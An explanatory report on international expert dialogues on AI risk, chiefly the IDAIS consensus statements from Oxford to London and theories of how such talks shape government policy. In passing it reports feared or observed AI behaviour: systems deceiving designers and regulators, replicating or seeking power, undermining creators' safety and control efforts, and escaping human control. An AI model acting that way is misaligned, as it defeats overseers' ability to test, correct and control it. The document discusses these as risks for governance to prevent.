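# Expert dialogues on AI risk and their influence on governments

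## What expert dialogues on AI risk are and how they are run

An expert dialogue on AI risk is a private, invitation-only meeting at which researchers and policy specialists try to agree on what governments should know or do about AI. The participants often come from rival countries, especially the United States and China. They speak only for themselves, and their agreements are not binding. The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which met at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025. Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. All three have won the Turing Award, which Tobin, reporting on the Venice meeting for the *New York Times*, called computing's equivalent of the Nobel Prize.

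Gardels (2024), in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, traces the format of these dialogues to 1955, when Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to warn jointly about nuclear weapons. About thirty scientists met two years later in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the Pugwash Conferences continued through the Cold War.

Most of the AI meetings concern extreme risks. The Venice participants named two: people losing control of very capable AI systems, and people using such systems maliciously, for example to build weapons or attack computer networks. Security specialists add the risk that AI could turn a crisis between armed rivals into a war that neither side wanted. Harms that are more likely but less extreme get less attention. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers published by the Institute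 for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, defends a narrow agenda because a group that discussed every possible harm would have time to cover each one only superficially.

### Who is in the room, and what they may repeat

Diplomats sort talks between countries by who takes part. In track 1, government representatives talk to each other. In track 2, the participants do not represent a government, though they may know officials well. In track 1.5, officials join non-government participants in an unofficial capacity.

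In May 2024, American and Chinese envoys held their governments' first official talks on AI in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described a meeting of unofficial experts from the two countries at almost the same time. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) covered a track 1.5 meeting in Beijing that August, where people from Chinese government agencies and think tanks met US participants, including the Asia Society.

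In a story carried by Dawn, a US State Department spokesperson described a limit of Track 2 after informal US–China talks on nuclear arms. Such talks could be "beneficial", the spokesperson told reporters, but could not replace negotiations in which participants speak with authority. On AI, though, the two governments have held few official talks. Xiao (2026) noted in September, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, that they had held no official AI dialogue since Geneva, although their presidents had agreed in May to start one.

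"Unofficial" also means different things for Chinese and American participants. Guest and colleagues expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer ties to their government, on average, than their American counterparts. Those ties can limit what they are free to say, and they affect how others interpret what they do say.

Many of these meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The Forum for Cooperation on AI, which brings together officials of seven governments and outside experts, follows this rule, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The forum had held 29 dialogues by March 2026, and Brookings publishes short summaries of what "participants" discussed without attributing remarks to anyone. Organisers can also keep the discussion private but publish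 the participants' names. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing but lists the members of both delegations.

Officials use the word "multi-stakeholder" for meetings that bring together governments, companies, civil society and academia. One example is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes as a platform for governments and "all relevant stakeholders". At an expert dialogue, the convener (the organisation that runs the meeting and sets its agenda) decides which stakeholders are relevant.

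### Four kinds of forum

IDAIS is a scientists' dialogue in which AI researchers do most of the talking. The meeting ends with a consensus statement, a short text that participants sign and publish.

Bilateral security dialogues aim at a different audience and need less publicity. The longest-running one on AI is between Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its organisers wrote in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that both sides had "deliberately worked with discretion", partly so that the two governments could gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. They later credited the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than mutual trust, in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, ran a similar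 dialogue between Chinese and European experts, who met four times in 2024 and 2025. CISS published the results in *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Governments host some scientific exchanges themselves. Singapore organised the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in May 2026. Its stated aim was to get public and private money into safety research so that the research keeps up with the technology. The exchange produced the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026).

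Mandated assessments are evidence reviews that governments commission, and they are closer to a long literature review than to a meeting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts. It belongs to a series ordered by the countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the text.

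The same people take part in several of these forums. Bengio is a convener of IDAIS and also chairs the mandated report. Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI Safety Institute, signed the Beijing and Venice statements. Fynn Heide, who runs the organisation behind IDAIS, contributed to a Singapore conference in April 2025, as SCAI's *Fynn Heide* (2025) shows. Matching recommendations from two forums are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the groups were independent.

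Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that tracks the field, counts 12 unofficial (track 2) dialogues between China and the West, according to a September 2026 piece by Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety. The figure excludes the government-hosted exchanges and the mandated reports.

### One meeting, step by step

The Venice meeting of September 2024 is a useful example because its organisers described its order of business. It lasted three days and was held at the Casa dei Tre Oci. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, announced the results in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) and credited four professors with convening the meeting: Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The host was the Safe AI Forum, then a project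 of FAR.AI. The forum has since become an independent non-profit, with FAR.AI's chief executive on its board, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The forum's partner in Venice was the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. Tobin reported that the philanthropist Nicolas Berggruen owned the building.

The sources of funding are only partly public. The organisers named no funders when they announced the statement. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum operating expenses* records two grants totalling $1,167,513 for the Safe AI Forum's work on AI policy, but does not link the money to the Venice dialogue. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists later funding explicitly for the dialogues, with $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

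The organisers also did not explain how they chose their guests. The best clue is the list of 31 signatories in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. About a third are from China, including the former diplomat Fu Ying and the chief scientist of the AI company Zhipu. A researcher from the American AI company Anthropic also signed, as did Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive at a Singapore government agency. On a strict reading, Ong's participation makes the Venice dialogue track 1.5 rather than track 2. Six of the signatories worked for the Safe AI Forum, FAR.AI or the Berggruen Institute, so a count of independent experts should exclude them.

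On the first day the scientists discussed the risks and what to do about them, in sessions on early-warning thresholds (levels of capability that suggest a system is nearing a danger point), AI safety institutes, international governance, and verification (ways to check whether a developer or a state is telling the truth about its AI). From these discussions they wrote a consensus statement built around the idea that AI safety is a "global public good".

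On the second day, policymakers and other experts joined the scientists, who presented the statement. The whole group discussed how the international community might put it into practice. FAR.AI's announcement mentions "former heads of state", but the organisers named only one, former Irish president Mary Robinson, who signed the statement. The organisers did not record whether the newcomers changed the text.

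The Beijing and Shanghai meetings followed the same sequence, with the finished statement presented to senior Chinese officials and company executives. This order keeps the scientists in control of what they sign. It probably also means that people who have worked in government see the proposals late, when they can endorse them but do little to change them.

That could matter, because the two groups seem to disagree about what is achievable. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six people active in track 2 or AI safety work, to rate twelve topics for government talks on AI safety. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix security holes in open-source software. The track 2 group was more hopeful on nearly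 everything. The sample was only thirteen people, most of them Kimmel's own contacts, though the direction of the gap is not surprising.

### The 2023 guide for organisers

Guest, Aird and Heide published their guide on 31 October 2023, the date IDAIS gives for its first meeting. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, Heide helped develop that meeting and later co-founded the Safe AI Forum. The guide is therefore a fair indication of how at least one organiser was thinking.

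Its evidence is thin, as its authors acknowledged. They argued by analogy from three earlier series or events: Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of recombinant DNA, and a set of workshops on AI ethics across cultures. They also drew on handbooks on track 2 diplomacy, which mostly deal with violent conflict, and on their own experience of safety dialogues, which they called limited.

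Organisers must decide whether to adopt the Chatham House Rule and whether to keep the guest list secret. The guide recommends the rule fairly firmly, because people speak more freely under it and a good proposal cannot suffer from its author's reputation. It concedes that the rule reduces accountability and might do more harm than good in meetings between governments. Its advice on hiding the guest list is more tentative. Secrecy protects people whom the public might attack for attending, but it reduces the meeting's credibility and can only keep the names from the public, since governments will find out anyway. As a compromise, the guide suggests naming some participants and saying openly that others are missing from the list. Asilomar is evidence for more openness on both questions, since its main organiser, Paul Berg, believed that inviting journalists had made the results more legitimate.

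A published readout, or summary, partly makes up for the privacy of the meetings. The guide says its main use is to create common knowledge. If American and Chinese experts each know that the other side is worried, it is harder for either to argue against precautions by saying the other will take none. Still, the guide expects most of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own institutions. If that is right, much of the effect leaves no public trace, so claims about influence are hard to prove or refute.

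The guide doesn't recommend either high or low turnover of participants. Bringing in new people creates more relationships, while repeated meetings make them stronger. IDAIS has tended to bring people back. Of the 31 Venice signatories, 18 signed again in Shanghai ten months later, and six people have signed all four statements: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, Heide, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI.

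One paper suggests holding the dialogues in a neutral place that all participants can reach without visa trouble, such as Singapore or Switzerland. IDAIS has instead alternated between Europe and China. This may also be fair to both sides, and it has twice given participants access to senior Chinese officials.

The advice to organisers is to choose participants who want to solve the problem, will follow the meeting's norms, can look beyond official positions and have good connections to the institutions that matter. These criteria are sensible for a productive meeting, but they also make agreement more likely from the start. A consensus statement is therefore weaker evidence of what AI experts in general believe than its list of famous names suggests.

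One danger that Guest and colleagues identified is that talk of catastrophe stirs up interest in AI capabilities. Anyone who argues that AI could cause a disaster is also arguing that AI will be very powerful, and a listener may conclude that their own side should build it first. They had seen people react this way, but offered only anecdotes as evidence. They recommended keeping the discussion on accidents and away from military uses. Bilateral security dialogues cannot follow this advice, because discussing military uses is a large part of their purpose.

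Participants may also lose standing at home. Critics can accuse them of consorting with an adversary, and officials may suspect them of conducting foreign policy without permission. This happened to people associated with Pugwash, which also lost credibility in the United States because so much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom many regarded as sympathetic to communism. The guide therefore recommends funders without a partisan reputation, guests from third countries, and a mix of hawks and doves. However, most third countries with leading AI researchers are US allies, so including them can make the dialogue look biased against China.

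The remaining danger is that researchers give away technical know-how. That could speed up the most advanced work, enable more people to do it, or make employers unwilling to let their staff attend. Organisers can set rules against sharing technical details and keep the discussion conceptual, but safety and capability research overlap so much that such rules are hard to follow. The authors thought the risk easy to exaggerate, since a researcher who wants to share technical insights can already publish a paper or give a talk. Their institute, IAPS, returned to the problem in *Topics for Track IIs*, which asks what participants can discuss without leaking sensitive information and adds the worry that they might disclose capabilities unintentionally.

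## What the International Dialogues on AI Safety have agreed

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023. By December 2026 the series had produced five consensus statements, which the organisers named after Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

FAR.AI organised the first meeting. Its announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, gave the purpose as informing talks between governments and preventing worst-case outcomes "including, but not limited to, human extinction". Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk then founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run the series since. The forum began as a fiscally sponsored project, using FAR.AI's legal standing as a charity until it had its own. It left FAR.AI in stages between late 2024 and May 2025.

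Each meeting has had different partners. The Ditchley Foundation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell heads at Berkeley, were the partners for Oxford. The Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) was the partner in Beijing, and the Berggruen Institute was the partner in Venice. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were the partners in Shanghai, and Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted London. At every meeting, someone who has signed IDAIS statements led at least one of the partners. For example, Yao is dean of the Qi Zhi Institute, and Robert Trager, who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, directs the Oxford initiative. Because the partners are mostly part of the group, their support is weak evidence of what outsiders think of it.

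### Oxford, October 2023

The "Oxford" meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near the city. Gardels mistakenly placed it at Bletchley Park, where governments held their AI Safety Summit shortly afterwards. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates the meeting to 18–20 October. The date on IDAIS's website, 31 October, is the day the organisers released the statement.

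CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the full text of the statement. Its 19 signatories thought that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity "in the coming decades". They worried about misuse in the near term, because people could easily get round the safety filters on the most capable systems, and those systems might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also worried that later systems might escape human control altogether, and that even AI that does what its designers intend could destabilise or take power from existing institutions.

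Participants in the dialogues asked governments to require registration from anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above some level of capability, including open-source copies and models derived from them. They also called for governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of developers' security and model safety. Developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments and their predictions of how their systems would behave.

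The signatories also wanted governments to define red lines. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down the system and every copy of it immediately. Before deploying a system, developers would have to convince regulators that it would not cross these lines, and for the most advanced models they would also have to do so during training. Russell said in the announcement that developers who could not show this "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The statement does not list any specific red lines.

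The signatories called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, the only figure in the text. They also called on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit safety research "in at least the same proportion".

Besides the four founders, the signatories included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, BAAI's chairman HongJiang Zhang, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Sana Khareghani, a former head of the UK Government Office for AI, and Karine Perset of the OECD also signed.

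### Beijing, March 2024

The Beijing meeting supplied the missing list. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 24 signatories proposed five red lines and said that they would add to them at later meetings:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: an AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts too.
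- Power seeking: a system must not take actions that "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Assisting weapon development: a system must not substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: a system must not be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
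- Deception: a system must not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception restrict what a system is *able* to do. A model that could attack a bank would cross the line even if it had never done so. This makes the rules strict, but it also lets a regulator, in principle, test for violations before release. The line on power seeking restricts conduct, so a regulator would have to watch the system in use or infer its behaviour from tests. The other four lines depend on the deception line, because tests reveal little about a system that can reliably fool the testers.

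Words such as "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently" leave much to judgement. The signatories seem to have known this, as they asked for methods to make the red lines measurable before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them. They also put the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

For enforcement, they asked governments to immediately start registering models and training runs above thresholds of capability or computing power. National regulators would then adopt requirements that matched a global standard. A country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of whether its rules met that standard. Losing market access is a severe sanction, and it is hard to see the United States or China letting outsiders judge their laws in this way. The signatories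 also repeated the one-third request and clarified that it applied to the AI research budgets of both developers and government funders.

This was the first statement Geoffrey Hinton signed. The former diplomat Fu Ying and the Tsinghua governance scholar Xue Lan also joined, as did Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, was among the executives who heard the scientists present the red lines. The Chinese officials there "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

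### Venice, September 2024

In Venice the participants turned to how states could enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals and explains how they would work in more detail than the two earlier texts.

Under the emergency preparedness proposal, each state would set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure, incident reporting, contingency plans, and tripwires (roughly, danger signs agreed in advance that set off a response). Later the body could set standards for checking compliance, and states could penalise each other for falling short, for example by restricting market access. The signatories wanted states to agree on these measures whatever they believed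 about when advanced AI would arrive, which is sensible because that dispute could otherwise delay an agreement for years.

The safety assurance framework would govern individual models, starting from early-warning thresholds tied to the Beijing red lines. Developers would need to do only limited testing on models below the thresholds. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, which the signatories defined as "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the design is safe. States could forbid further training or deployment until independent experts had approved it. Outside auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records.

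After release, developers would monitor the model's behaviour, and software would test whether the assumptions behind the safety case still held. For example, if a safety case assumed that a model had no internet access, the software could shut the model down when it detected a connection.

The signatories asked for more than tests because tests give only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. But they also wrote that the science needed to control very advanced AI did not yet exist. If that is right, no developer could write an honest safety case for such a system, and a strict version of the framework would stop work above the thresholds until that science existed. The statement leaves this implicit, and I suspect many governments would read the framework as a paperwork requirement when it is closer to a conditional halt.

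The proposed independent verification research is meant to let states check safety claims without trusting whoever makes them. A state could confirm a developer's test results, and later perhaps another state's declarations about its large training runs, without seeing commercial or military secrets. The methods the signatories listed were independent audits, software that records what a system has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They cited the precedent of arms control, where trusted verification had let rival states commit to agreements despite wider tensions. Many governments and philanthropists would pay for the research, so that no single funder could control it.

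The funding target is less clear than it was in Beijing. The official text calls for funds that grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, as does the Chinese version in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). The version Gardels printed calls for "a third". It also defines a safety case more softly, requiring it only to show a low probability of harm. Gardels most likely quoted a draft, in which case the participants removed the figure at a late stage. The published record doesn't show who wanted it removed.

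### Shanghai, July 2025

The fourth meeting, on 22–25 July 2025, dealt with deception and loss of control. Its statement, the Shanghai Consensus, warns that some systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) judged that much of the content echoed earlier statements but that this warning was new, because the earlier statements had described the risks as largely in the future. That is true of loss of control, but the Oxford signatories had already written about misuse as a present risk.

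IDAIS makes three main requests. Developers of advanced models should have to provide assurance that their models are safe, through rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and monitoring before and after deployment. The international community should set "global verifiable red lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add safety afterwards.

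The word "verifiable" is the main advance on the Beijing list of red lines. It connects that list to the Venice research agenda, because a red line is of little use to a rival state that cannot check whether anyone has crossed it. The focus on "actions" or behaviour also suggests a shift away from the Beijing lines that limited what AI systems are able to do, though a rule about behaviour is harder to enforce before harm occurs.

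Some press coverage overstated how new the statement was. In *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Jin (2025) described it as the first global call to keep AI under human control, but the Oxford signatories had asked for "sufficient human control" almost two years earlier.

### London, April 2026

The London meeting took place at the Royal Society on 17–19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the statement in Chinese and English. The statement is mainly about malicious use of AI. It mentions loss of control only as a later danger, and says the present danger of misuse should serve as a warning of it.

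The signatories argued that AI helps non-state actors, from terrorist groups to lone individuals, by allowing less skilled people to cause harm and by increasing the harm that anyone can cause. They wrote that frontier AI systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They also said that in two years such systems had gone from scoring well below PhD-level biology experts to outperforming them on open-ended questions, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting.

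The signatories mainly asked states to recognise a "common threat" and commit to preventing it. They gave the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination. The earlier Oxford, Beijing and Venice texts named no countries.

The signatories asked governments to better protect critical infrastructure against cyberattacks and to build their own capacity to test frontier models. They said governments and developers should jointly set thresholds of cyber capability. A model that reached one would have to be tested before deployment, and its developer might have to delay the release. During the delay, vetted defenders would get early access to repair the weaknesses the model could find. Developers of the most dangerous models would then verify users' identities and watch for misuse. The signatories also wanted governments to share signs of AI-enabled attacks across borders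 and to pay for longer-term repairs, such as replacing old systems and rewriting code in languages that rule out common memory errors.

They wanted the thresholds fixed by "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", but did not define the compact or name its parties. Since governments and developers would set the thresholds together, the compact could be a binding agreement between a state and its companies, but it could also be legislation or a treaty. A delay matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot recall them once released.

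On biology, the signatories asked developers to restrict the most dangerous capabilities and datasets to vetted users until better defences exist. They asked developers of open-weight models to study and adopt ways to remove high-risk biological knowledge from training data. They also asked governments to give the relevant authorities early access to models that might help people make biological weapons, under a tiered system like laboratory safety levels, and to coordinate on mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which the signatories called "an immediate priority".

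The official English version puts the stakes at "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the official Chinese version puts them at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This is probably a translation error, though an odd one in a document meant for governments on both sides.

### The London forecast so far

The London statement predicted that, on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, by about April 2027. The signatories also expected significant damage from AI-enabled attacks in that time, but thought urgent action could keep it from harming society as a whole.

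Official reports from autumn 2026 support the prediction of more attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, more than seven times the daily rate in spring, when there were fewer than 200 a month. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total is not limited to AI-assisted attacks. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new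 warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026).

The evidence on state-level capabilities is weaker. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. That does not sound like the capabilities of a state intelligence service. But speed and scale used to require a large staff, and the London signatories counted scale as part of the danger. "Certain state-level capabilities" is vague enough that both sides could claim to be right in April. As of early December, the forecast looks right about the direction of events, but its boldest claim is unproven.

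### How the requests changed

| Statement | Main danger | Red lines | Money for safety research | Main means of enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford, 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | Requested, but not defined | One third of AI research budgets | Registration, audits, shutdown |
| Beijing, 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | Five listed | One third of AI research budgets | Registration, market access |
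| Venice, 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | Refers to Beijing's | "A significant fraction" of global AI research spending | Safety cases, audits, an international body |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Deception and loss of control | To be global and verifiable | Investment in safe-by-design research | Safety assurance, an international body |
| London, 2026 | Attacks by non-state actors | Not mentioned | Sustained public funding, no figure | Capability thresholds in a "legal compact" |

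The requests became more specific about who should do what. The Oxford text called on governments to prevent reckless competition. The London text set out measures specific enough that an official could ask a cybersecurity agency which ones it had started.

In London, the signatories did not repeat much of the earlier programme, including the one-third target, mandatory registration, the link to market access and the international body to oversee safety rules. They asked leading countries to build testing capacity at home and to share information. The word "existential" appears in the Oxford and Beijing texts but not in those from Venice or London. Oxford's demand that operators shut down every copy of a dangerous system is also hard to reconcile with London's point that open-weight releases are irreversible.

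The most striking change is that the London text omits the red lines, because it describes systems that seem close to two of them. The Beijing signatories had ruled out AI that substantially helps people design weapons of mass destruction, and AI that can launch seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Two years later, the London signatories cited controlled studies in which AI gave "substantial" help with virology protocols, and wrote that some systems could carry out offensive operations that had once taken specialists weeks. They did not say whether any system had crossed a red line.

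The group may still stand by its earlier requests, since each meeting had its own theme and London's was narrow. The choice of theme may still have been tactical, because the US and Chinese governments can both regard criminals and terrorists as enemies, while limits on the most advanced systems would bind their own companies. The former US officials whom Kimmel surveyed were hopeful about using new models to fix security holes in open-source software, which is similar to the London meeting's proposal to give defenders early access.

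### Who started and stopped signing

Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reported that all four founders signed the declaration. Bengio, Yao and Russell have now signed all five IDAIS statements, and Ya-Qin Zhang probably has too. IDAIS's list of Venice signatories omits Zhang, but this looks like a mistake, since Zhang helped convene that meeting.

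The people who signed a statement are not always the people who attended the meeting in person. Hinton signed the Beijing statement, but Concordia AI thought his 2025 trip to Shanghai was his first visit to China. Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi took part in the Venice meeting remotely, according to Tsinghua AIR. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting but is not listed as a signatory, although two of the laboratory's researchers are.

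The Chinese institutions represented among the signatories have changed more than the founders have. BAAI had three signatories in Beijing, two in Venice and none in Shanghai, and Zeng Yi stopped signing after Venice. The Shanghai AI Laboratory first appeared in Venice. Some of these changes may only reflect who hosted. Shanghai also had two new signatories from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that evaluates AI systems, advises on policy and helps set standards. They probably have a more direct way to influence Chinese policy than most of the professors.

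Company participation has been patchy. Zhipu's chief executive signed in Beijing and its chief scientist in Venice, but nobody from the company signed in Shanghai. ByteDance appears only on the Beijing list. A co-founder of the Chinese start-up Stepfun and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, joined in Shanghai. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in both Venice and Shanghai. None of the first four lists gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta as anyone's employer, though they are among the companies that would have to carry out the requests.

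## The case that expert dialogues shape what governments do

The argument is that expert dialogues influence governments by helping to define the problem, even though no IDAIS statement is binding and few signatories have authority over government officials. A government cannot pursue its interests in a new technology until someone has explained what the technology does, and the people who explain it affect what the government then wants. On this view, scientists have the most influence before negotiations start, while officials are still working out what there is to negotiate.

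Supporters also point to history. Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting, credited Pugwash with influence on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. He thought AI scientists could have similar influence because they know the technology from the inside and, unlike the companies scaling it up, are "disinterested". Several signatories work for AI companies, however, so the word fits some better than others. The claim about Pugwash still deserves a serious test, because these private meetings of scientists were well worth holding if even one of those treaties owed much to them.

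### Why governments turn to experts

The academic version of the argument comes from the political scientist Peter Haas, who in 1992 introduced a set of studies on what he called epistemic communities. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defined such a community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy there. The members may come from different disciplines, but they have four things in common:

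- Shared values, which give them a reason to act.
- Shared causal beliefs about what produces the problem, from which they work out what different policies would do.
- Shared notions of validity, meaning agreed standards for judging whether a claim in their field is true.
- A common policy enterprise, meaning a set of problems to which they apply their skills, presumably because they think people will be better off as a result.

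A whole profession is not an epistemic community, because its members want different things. Economists as a whole don't qualify, though Keynesian economists might. Interest groups don't qualify either. Haas expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas a lobby would carry on.

The IDAIS signatories fit most of this description. They want to prevent catastrophe, they broadly agree on how AI could cause one, and they have a programme of testing and regulation. They are weakest on validity, because AI researchers do not yet agree on what test would show that a very capable system is safe. The Venice signatories themselves wrote that the science needed to control such systems did not exist. The lack of agreement matters because, as Haas observed, politics tends to settle an issue when the evidence is ambiguous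 and the experts have split into factions.

Uncertainty creates demand for experts. Haas had two kinds in mind: a state may depend on what other states choose, and it may be unable to foresee all the consequences of its own actions. Officials then need someone to explain how a process works and what would follow from interfering with it, because raw data and guesses about a rival's intentions are not enough.

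Officials often fail to notice how little they understand until a crisis or shock forces them to ask for help. Experts can cause the shock by publishing a finding that reaches the news. Afterwards, leaders may not know who their allies are or which policy would help them stay in power, and their usual procedures may stop working. Experts can then explain what caused the problem, say who would gain or lose from each response, and draft a policy. They can also narrow the choice by persuading officials that some options won't work. Haas thought experts' influence would last longest where they took posts in ministries and international secretariats.

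Haas did not claim that experts usually get their way. How far their ideas spread depends on which states have power, and earlier research had found that scientists influenced American policy only slightly and temporarily. One of the 1992 studies, on economic planning after the Second World War, found that agreement among experts mattered only in areas away from the main political fights. Leaders may also consult experts to justify a decision they have already made.

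Researchers have tested the theory of epistemic communities less than its fame suggests. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the concept had changed little since 1992 and that most researchers had applied it narrowly to groups of scientists. The theory is a good guide to when expert influence is plausible, but showing that experts had influence in a particular case requires separate evidence.

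### Five routes from a private meeting to a policy

The most obvious way for expert dialogues to influence governments is to supply ideas. Officials spend most of their time on current business and may have none left to work out how, say, two rival states could check each other's large training runs, while a dialogue participant can spend months on the question. Participants who know their government's concerns but do not speak for it can also discuss options that a negotiator could not mention without seeming to offer them. Guest and colleagues listed some proposals that a dialogue might develop this way, including licensing the most advanced training runs and tracking large clusters of AI chips.

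Rani points out in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* that this route also requires participants to pass the idea to officials and officials to adopt it. Even an excellent proposal can fail at either step.

Dialogues can also create a shared vocabulary. Negotiators cannot agree to restrict "autonomous replication" if the term means different things in English and Chinese. Guest and colleagues suggested that experts compile glossaries of safety terms, and thought that compiling them might itself build cooperation. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a Geneva Graduate Institute research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, drew on surveys and interviews with experts and found that near-term cooperation was most feasible in areas such as agreed lists of risks, incident reporting and training. None of these requires a country to reveal sensitive technical details.

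The vocabulary of a dialogue can also exclude some participants. In the 1960s, American and Soviet scientists at Pugwash discussed nuclear weapons in terms of deterrence, while Japanese participants wanted to abolish them, according to research that John Krige summarises in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019).

Expert dialogues can also influence governments by giving them deniability. A government may want to know whether its rival would accept a limit on some weapon, but fear looking weak if it asks. An academic can raise the idea instead. If the other side reacts badly, the government can say the academic was speaking privately.

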